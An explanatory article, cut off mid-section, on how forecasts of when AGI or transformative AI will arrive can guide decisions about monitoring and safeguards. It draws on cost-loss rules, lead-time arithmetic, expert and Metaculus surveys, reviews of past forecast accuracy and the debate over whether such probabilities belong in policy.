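# Using forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive to guide risk monitoring and mitigation

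## What a timeline forecast says and what a decision needs from it

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Survey teams, forecasting platforms and small modelling groups publish these forecasts, usually for milestones near or above human ability. Governments, funders and AI companies use them to help decide what to monitor, which safeguards to build and when to begin. A date alone is rarely enough to make these decisions. Whether a safeguard is worth starting this year also depends on how long it takes to build, what it costs and what it would prevent, so two people who expect advanced AI in the same year can reasonably act differently.

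### Which milestone, and which event

The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Sources differ on how capable the AI must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sets it at the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much harder milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

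Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold for superintelligence. They use the term only for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does the work perhaps ten times faster.

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, so it is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some rough thresholds, any one of which would be enough: the AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord acknowledges that such thresholds are vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan for from the valley but can't find the edge of once they are in the mist. He also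 notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems already qualify as AGI.

Even after defining the milestone, forecasters mix up three events that can be years apart. First, an AI system shows a capability, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely. Then productivity, employment or national security begins to change measurably. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), so past lags are a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take.

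Which event matters depends on the harm. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists. Job losses come with deployment, which leaves more time to watch and adjust.

### Reading a lopsided distribution

Most timeline forecasts rise steeply to a peak and then fall off in a long tail of later years. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord reproduces, the mode (the single most likely year) is 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because so much of the probability is in the tail. The median, the date with even odds on either side, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears all this properly explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when advanced AI will arrive. Ord thinks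 this conclusion is slightly unfair but still a much better summary than "four years".

People confuse modes with medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) says that several newspapers compared the group's old modal year with a newer median-type figure. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. A commenter on the group's blog asked why it expected a superhuman coder to arrive after AGI, which would make no sense. The group did not expect this. The commenter had compared a mode for AGI with a median for the coder.

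*What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline* explains that forecasters who put some probability on AGI never arriving can't give a finite mean arrival time. They must either quote a median or average over only the futures in which AGI arrives.

A planner also needs a number that none of these summaries contains: the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. Write F(t) for the probability of arrival by the end of year t. The chance in year t, given no arrival earlier, is

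[F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

The same formula works for longer periods. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. If the current term ends without such an AI, 72% of the probability remains, and the chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or 49%. If that term passes too, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or 35%. The original forecast gives the years from 2033 to 2037 only about 3% each. Someone who reaches 2033 without such an AI, and still trusts the forecast, would give them roughly 10% each.

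Whether this chance rises or falls over time depends on the forecaster's reasons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a method that treats each period of research as a trial and updates the odds to reflect that AGI has not yet arrived. The simplest case is Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n+2), so each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance rises before it falls, because he thinks a particular process is nearing completion.

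### A date, or a route to it

An aggregate timing estimate gives a date for a broad milestone but does not describe how the world gets there. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. These results are informative about the mood of the field, but they do not show why the median moved or what to look at next.

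A mechanism-specific model breaks an outcome into causal steps that someone can estimate, watch or change. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project contains a very small one. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses for the model's three inputs are that AI now speeds up software engineers by a factor of 2 (the coding uplift), that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

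The guesses are uncertain and the constant doubling time is an assumption, but the model can show where a disagreement about the forecast comes from. Raising the finishing line from 20 to 32 lengthens the wait by less than four months. Lowering today's uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the minimum, more than doubles the wait. Measuring how much faster engineers work now would therefore do more to narrow this forecast than debating the finishing line.

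The same update also states that its dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if a stated capability, event or policy occurs. If a government slows development and the Automated Coder comes late, that won't make the forecast wrong, but a planner who took it for a prediction of what will happen will have made a mistake. Conditional forecasts are most useful in pairs, where one gives the chance of a harm with a safeguard in place and the other gives the chance without it. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official who is given only a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether any particular action would change it.

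An indicator is a quantity, such as coding uplift, that people watch because a change in it should change their beliefs or plans. A trigger is a level of an indicator at which they have agreed in advance to respond, or at least to review the plan. For instance, the RAND team suggests that planners should revisit any assumption of late arrival once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI companies use stricter triggers when they define risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they require certain safeguards. Sarma and colleagues are wary of fully automatic responses because AI has already crossed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, such as passing professional examinations, and no single crossing changed policy very much.

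### When acting is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have long had a rule for turning a probability into a decision, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, state the rule for a person who will lose L if some event happens but can avoid the loss by paying C beforehand. If the event has probability p, the expected loss from doing nothing is pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/L. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking at any probability above 10%, even when the event is unlikely.

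Palmer and Richardson also show what a person gives up by relying on a single best guess. For heavy rain over Europe in the summer of 2014, they compared a single high-resolution run of the weather model with an ensemble of runs, whose spread gives a probability. For users with a very low or very high ratio of cost to loss, the single run had no value, because they did at least as well by knowing how often rain that heavy usually falls. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio. Most safeguards against severe AI harms have a low ratio, since they cost little compared with the losses they might prevent, so a single date is probably least useful for deciding on them. The analogy is limited because meteorologists check their probabilities against the weather every day, while nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI.

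The rule needs two adjustments to fit AI. The probability must be the probability that the harm would occur without the safeguard and that the safeguard would prevent it. The loss, L, must be only the loss that this one measure would avert. If L is the loss from an entire catastrophe, C/L is close to zero and the rule endorses almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the popular argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing. They add that the cost of early action, C, includes effects that are hard to count, such as compliance burdens that favour large incumbents and research that nobody pursues. Narrowing L and counting these effects both raise the threshold, sometimes by a lot.

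The rule also assumes that someone can estimate p. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI timing seems to be a case of this, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. If every credible probability lies above C/L, the decision is clear despite the disagreement. If some lie above C/L and others below, planners need another method, such as RAND's approach to acting without an agreed date.

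### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. Decision-makers who account for it need to ask whether advanced AI will arrive in a particular stretch of years, rather than whether it will arrive at all.

Take a safeguard that needs three years to build, and compare starting now with starting in two years. If AI arrives within three years, neither start is early enough. If it arrives more than five years from now, either start will do. Starting now helps only if AI arrives between three and five years from now. Let F(t) now mean the probability of arrival within t years, T the lead time, d the delay under consideration, L the loss averted and c the extra cost of the earlier start. Then starting now is better when

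[F(T + d) − F(T)] × L > c.

The median appears nowhere in this.

Suppose it is the end of 2026, and two forecasters, A and B, both have a median forecast of 2035 for the arrival of advanced AI. A safeguard takes three years to complete, and starting it now costs 1 unit more than starting it in two years. If it is ready in time, it averts a loss of 10 units. The probability threshold for starting now is therefore 1/10, or 10%.

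| AI arrives (all figures invented) | What starting now changes | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2029 | Nothing, too early for either start | 3% | 10% |
| 2030 or 2031 | The safeguard is ready in time | 5% | 25% |
| 2032 to the median in 2035 | Nothing, ready either way | 42% | 15% |
| After the median | Nothing, ready either way | 50% | 50% |

Starting now costs 1 for both A and B. It averts an expected loss of 0.5 for A, so A should wait, and 2.5 for B, so B should start. They should act differently even though a newspaper would report that they agree.

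A can hold off now and still start the project later. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, A faces the same choice again, with a window that now covers 2032 and 2033. If A's 42% is spread evenly over the years it covers, about 24% falls in that window, which is well over the threshold, so A should begin then. A can therefore use a full distribution to decide when to start as well as whether to start today.

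Under this formula, more alarming news can weaken the case for a slow safeguard. If B's 25% moves from 2030 and 2031 to 2028, the three-year project loses nearly all its value because it would finish too late. B should then look for a measure that takes six months. Its window for starting now instead of in two years runs from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Sarma and colleagues also favour measures that people can carry out quickly, and they advise beginning at once, because many of their own proposals would not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. Expanded unemployment insurance and retraining programmes are slow measures, since they need years of legislation and administration before anyone has lost a job to AI. Toby Ord's argument for planning across early and late arrival addresses how to divide effort between fast and slow measures.

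The example makes a questionable simplification by treating arrival as a deadline after which a safeguard is worthless. An essay from Multiplier proposes instead to forecast when people will make the decisions that matter most, some of which come after the milestone. It uses figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who sees a roughly even chance that AI fully automates AI research by March 2031 but would place 40% of the important decisions after 2036. For a safeguard that is still useful late, such as a body of trained inspectors, a planner should put the dates of such decisions into F. For one that must be in place before a dangerous model exists, treating arrival as the deadline is about right.

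### When to wait for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is real, but weighing these risks in a particular case can give quite a definite answer.

In the invented example, an official who thinks A and B equally likely to be right would give the critical window a 15% chance. For this official, starting now is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 more than starting in two years. If a free study could immediately reveal which forecaster is right, the official would start now if it was B, gaining 1.5, and hold off if it was A, losing nothing. The average gain would be 0.75, so the study would be worth up to 0.25. But if the study takes a year and the official waits for it, a safeguard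 started after the answer B would be ready only at the end of 2030, in time for half of the critical window. It would avert 1.25 on average, and if starting one year early costs half as much extra as starting two years early, the gain would be 0.75. Since B is right only half the time, waiting for the study is worth about 0.38, less than the 0.5 from starting now. The official should therefore start now, even though the study is free and its answer would be perfect.

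Evidence is worth waiting for when it could change the decision, when it will arrive soon relative to the time available to act, and when a wrong commitment would be hard to undo. General agreement on the date of AGI falls far short of the second condition. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the most hurried responses are still possible. It makes more sense to wait for a specific measurement with a due date, such as a trial of how much faster engineers work with AI.

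Irreversibility can be a reason for or against delay, depending on what cannot be undone. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a theoretical paper, models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Society learns which it is both by scaling the technology up and by letting time pass, and it cannot scale back down. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if bad news arrives, but it delays the benefits. This is a reason to deploy the technology more slowly. It supports delaying a safeguard only to the extent that the safeguard is also hard to reverse, and that delay leaves people exposed to a harm that may be even harder to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling also gives society time to build protections, which, in the terms used above, moves the arrival date instead of the starting date.

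Decision-makers can often take a small first step instead of committing fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that must decide whether to adopt AI while AI keeps improving. Like waiting, a pilot leaves the larger decision open, but it also teaches the firm about its own operations at a limited cost. A similar approach can work for a safeguard with a three-year lead time if its slowest parts are also its cheapest. A government might hire the staff and draft the testing rules this year, then delay building the laboratories until the indicators change.

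## Expert surveys and forecasting panels as guides to urgency

Officials who want real probabilities for calculations like these often turn first to a survey of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

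### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The 2047 date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers comes from this survey, which called the milestone "high-level machine intelligence". Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which need not be the date that a typical researcher would name.

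The same calculation had given 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The date therefore moved only one year earlier in six years, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for concrete tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Perhaps a forecast of something decades away depends mostly on a person's general impression of the field, which ChatGPT changed a great deal.

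Grace and colleagues also asked 774 people about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2164 in the survey a year earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Oddly, the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks, and the earlier surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

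Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed, but several differences between the two sets of questions may matter. People asked about occupations began by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Dwelling on hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would replace people rather than when machines could, although the instructions ruled this out. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

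Forecasts also depend on how the same question is worded. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Respondents who named years gave even odds of machines that can do every task within 17 years, by 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached even odds at 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either wording was more accurate, so they weighted them equally, which produced the combined forecast of 2047. The shift toward earlier dates since 2022 is more reliable, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast from that survey.

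*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. One official may therefore read "even odds by 2047" and another "20% by 2048" from the same survey, which is a good reason to follow Adamczewski's advice not to quote a median alone.

All these figures are beliefs from 2023, and such beliefs can shift earlier or later. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people in 2019 who had taken the 2016 survey and found that the group's date for even odds had shifted from 2062 to 2076.

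### More recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month or so. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, a more varied group than the AI authors. Of the 277 who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

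*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth round of the institute's survey, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

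Anyone who quotes 2050 on its own leaves out the "if". Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which the institute can score, and only indirectly about whether the system exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question for conflating the two and argued that many respondents had probably misread it. The institute corrected its description of that question but maintained that its main findings stood. Agreement that AGI has arrived could easily come some years after the event, since people already argue about whether it has happened.

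Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In April 2026 the combined estimate of about 1,800 forecasters for the first general AI system was August 2032. To qualify, the system must withstand questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine and have robotic skills good enough for assembly work, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In 2023 the estimate had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, and it is still about the same after three more years of rapid progress. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, gives a median of 2031 and a lower quartile of 2027 as of February 2026. The lower quartile means that the pooled forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2027, though the newsletter incorrectly describes it as one forecaster in four expecting AGI by then.

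The heads of AI companies expect advanced AI even sooner. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts LEAP's experts with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the laboratory leaders' estimates at one to four years. These leaders have early access to unreleased systems, but they also have investors to persuade and seldom define the milestone as exactly as a forecasting panel must.

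| Forecast | Milestone | Early chance | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 20% by 2039 (derived) | Late 2050s (derived) |
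| *AGI Timelines*, on Metaculus, February 2026 | General AI system, including robotics | 25% by 2027 | 2031 |
| Wladawsky-Berger, on company leaders, 2025 | Human-level AI, loosely defined | None given | 2026 to 2029 (predicted dates) |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. The Metaculus definition requires physical skills and the LEAP definition does not, which should make the Metaculus date later, but it is more than twenty years earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from who answers. People choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus, whereas the institute recruited economists and policy researchers who might never have volunteered a date.

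### How forecasts made in 2025 turned out

Many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, though none of the AGI dates can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of results. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and later joined the LEAP panel, so he is partly reviewing his own record. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

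| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
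| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above the panel's average or at least higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by more than the table shows. The forecast of task length became outdated particularly quickly. It uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that times human experts on software tasks and then finds the longest ones that AI can do reliably. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

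Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Todd reports that another survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, gave a median of about 2054. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September. LEAP's experts came closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, though the most sceptical quarter of them put it at 30%. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the most common type of answer was computing and mathematics.

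Other reviews are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different set of predictions. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group underestimated results on a test of simple computer use by 13 points and on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and judged the experts' overall sense of pace "just right". An older analysis of Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

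Todd's misses are weaker evidence for moving an AGI date than their number suggests, because they largely share one cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasters hedged, and it lasted. The size of the error also varied enormously. FrontierMath scores came more than three years early, revenue came about five months early, and GDP was roughly as expected, so there is no single correction to apply to 2050. Multiplying the company leaders' four years by Todd's factor of one to three gives a range of four to twelve years, and he derived that factor from predictions about the next few months.

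It makes more sense to ask why someone expected a late date. The September result in mathematics removes the reason for a 2050 AGI forecast if the forecaster thought AI would take until then to do original mathematics, but it matters much less if they thought AI would be slow to master the messy parts of ordinary professional work. LEAP's experts also gave their AGI dates in the spring, before that result, so 2050 may no longer reflect what they think.

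### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using forecasts of human extinction from AI. They start from the political principle that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, and they argue that a forecaster's number is not an explanation unless it is based on a method.

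Insurers can justify their numbers with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, such as accidents among drivers in the same city, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. The proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can justify an estimate for a rare asteroid impact because physics relates the size of an asteroid to its effects and to how often one hits, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The upper quartile of the experts' estimates was at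 least a hundred times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot tell us whether to trust their forecasts of rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Only about 1% of her forecasts are wrong, and those barely hurt her score. If her floor is ε, her average disadvantage per forecast is of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, while the random noise in the scores stays about the same size. Telling the two forecasters apart by their scores therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when ε is 1%. Under the Brier score,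 which squares the errors, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

This part of the argument does not apply to timing forecasts, where the probabilities are seldom tiny. If a forecaster gives 70% to events whose true probability is 50%, an accurate rival has a 95% chance of having the better Brier score after about 70 independent questions. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They think AI milestones can be forecast, and that skill on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. But 70 questions about AI progress over the same 18 months are far from independent, as Todd's misses show.

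Their other objections apply with more force to AGI dates, because nobody has a settled theory of what AGI requires and the outcome is ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which in their view made the answer nearly useless for policy. Milestones that are easy to score tend to matter less. People can check benchmark forecasts but not extinction forecasts, and forecasts of distant AGI dates fall somewhere in between. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a related open problem. AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary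 ones.

The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismisses Narayanan and Kapoor's whole essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about any event. This criticism mostly doesn't apply, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They object to governments acting on those probabilities when nobody can justify them.

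Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that officials will form some view of the risk anyway, and that words like "negligible" hide it. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major AI-enabled cyberattack, which this person thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The mistake somewhat helps her case, since nobody could have caught it if she had written "negligible".

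Hickman also sees value in how a forecast changes over time. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspaper articles confidently predicted an invasion and others confidently ruled it out. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecast dates for AGI, though, have often shifted without anyone being able to say which news caused the change.

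Readers who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised two further problems. One argued that if the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another asked what the probability of extinction assumes about precautions. Climate scientists can describe a future without mitigation, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them sellable, so a future with no safety work is hard to define. Timing forecasts have a milder version of this problem when they don't specify whether governments will slow development.

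A contributor to Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests using such probabilities only by comparing them with decision thresholds, much as the cost-loss rule does. This is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's harshest conclusion, that policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys of researchers, because even a vague figure can be clearly above or below a threshold.

### What a median date can justify

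A government could start the three-year safeguard discussed earlier at the end of 2026 or two years later, and the early start helps only if AI arrives in 2030 or 2031. Spreading each forecast's probability evenly between its published dates gives that window about 12% on the February Metaculus figures, 4% on the 2023 survey's figures for tasks, and 3% on LEAP's. At the same 10% threshold as before, only a government that trusts Metaculus should start early. If the safeguard would avert a loss a hundred times the extra cost of starting early, the threshold falls to 1% and starting early is justified under all three forecasts, even though their medians are decades apart.

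Surveys can therefore support a general claim that preparation is urgent, and help a government decide how soon to hire technical staff or how often to review its plans. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and every forecast here except the one for occupations gives a real, if sometimes small, probability of arrival by the early 2030s. Surveys also measure how worried experts are. In 2023, about 35% of AI researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show a trend. The 350 foreign policy experts in the Council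 on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* agreed that governments are failing to keep up, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

Survey answers about which AI scenarios are most concerning are hard to use for choosing safeguards. When Grace and colleagues asked which scenarios deserved concern over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes, and 73% about AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. People may rate a scenario highly because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues say that their results cannot separate the two. A government that funded safeguards in this order would therefore put deepfakes ahead of pandemics without knowing which of these reasons lay behind the ratings.

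Grace and colleagues also asked what drives AI progress, which might have helped a government see where it could slow that progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with half as much of each input, including funding, training data and researchers' effort. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most. So many people answered that halving an input would have made no difference, or would have eliminated all progress, that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. Even a reliable answer would have concerned the speed of AI as a whole. To choose between screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing hospital computers, a government needs to know how much AI adds to the danger each measure addresses and how much of that added danger the measure would remove, neither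 of which it can learn from a date for AGI.

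## Toby Ord's argument for planning across early and late arrival

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from a year or two to most of a century away, depending on the forecaster and the milestone. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that hardly anyone is in a position to say which forecast is right. He thinks planners should consider all the credible dates and divide their work among them.

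### Why disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord's argument starts from forecasters' disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range around one of these dates gives the other side almost no chance of being right, although when equally informed people disagree, the other side should be right about half the time. An outsider should therefore combine the forecasts, which gives a wider distribution than most of the individual forecasts.

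Part of the gap between Amodei and Erdil comes from their different milestones. A 2023 exercise is better evidence because Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast the same milestone, when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped considerably. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Epoch AI also collected that year's leading estimates, and each had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

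Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. By this he means AI that could take over the world and that has doubled the rate of progress. He gave the same figures in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, and explained why he tends to expect it later than many of his colleagues do. Nobody knows how many abilities AI must still master after it passes the current benchmarks. Companies can't keep increasing computing power as fast once they have diverted the existing chips to AI. And the recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer. An AI learning to run a profitable café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The September result in mathematics does little to weaken this last reason, because computers can check proofs.

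The argument from disagreement doesn't determine how much weight each expert deserves. Someone who gives Kokotajlo's view 80% of the weight and Erdil's 20% will plan quite differently from someone who splits the weight evenly, though both are mixing the two views. Averaging can also count an opinion twice if the experts have already adjusted towards one another. These problems affect the shape of the distribution but leave it wide. To defend a narrow distribution, a planner would need to be nearly certain that one camp has understood the problem and the others haven't.

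### Picking a date, and waiting for one

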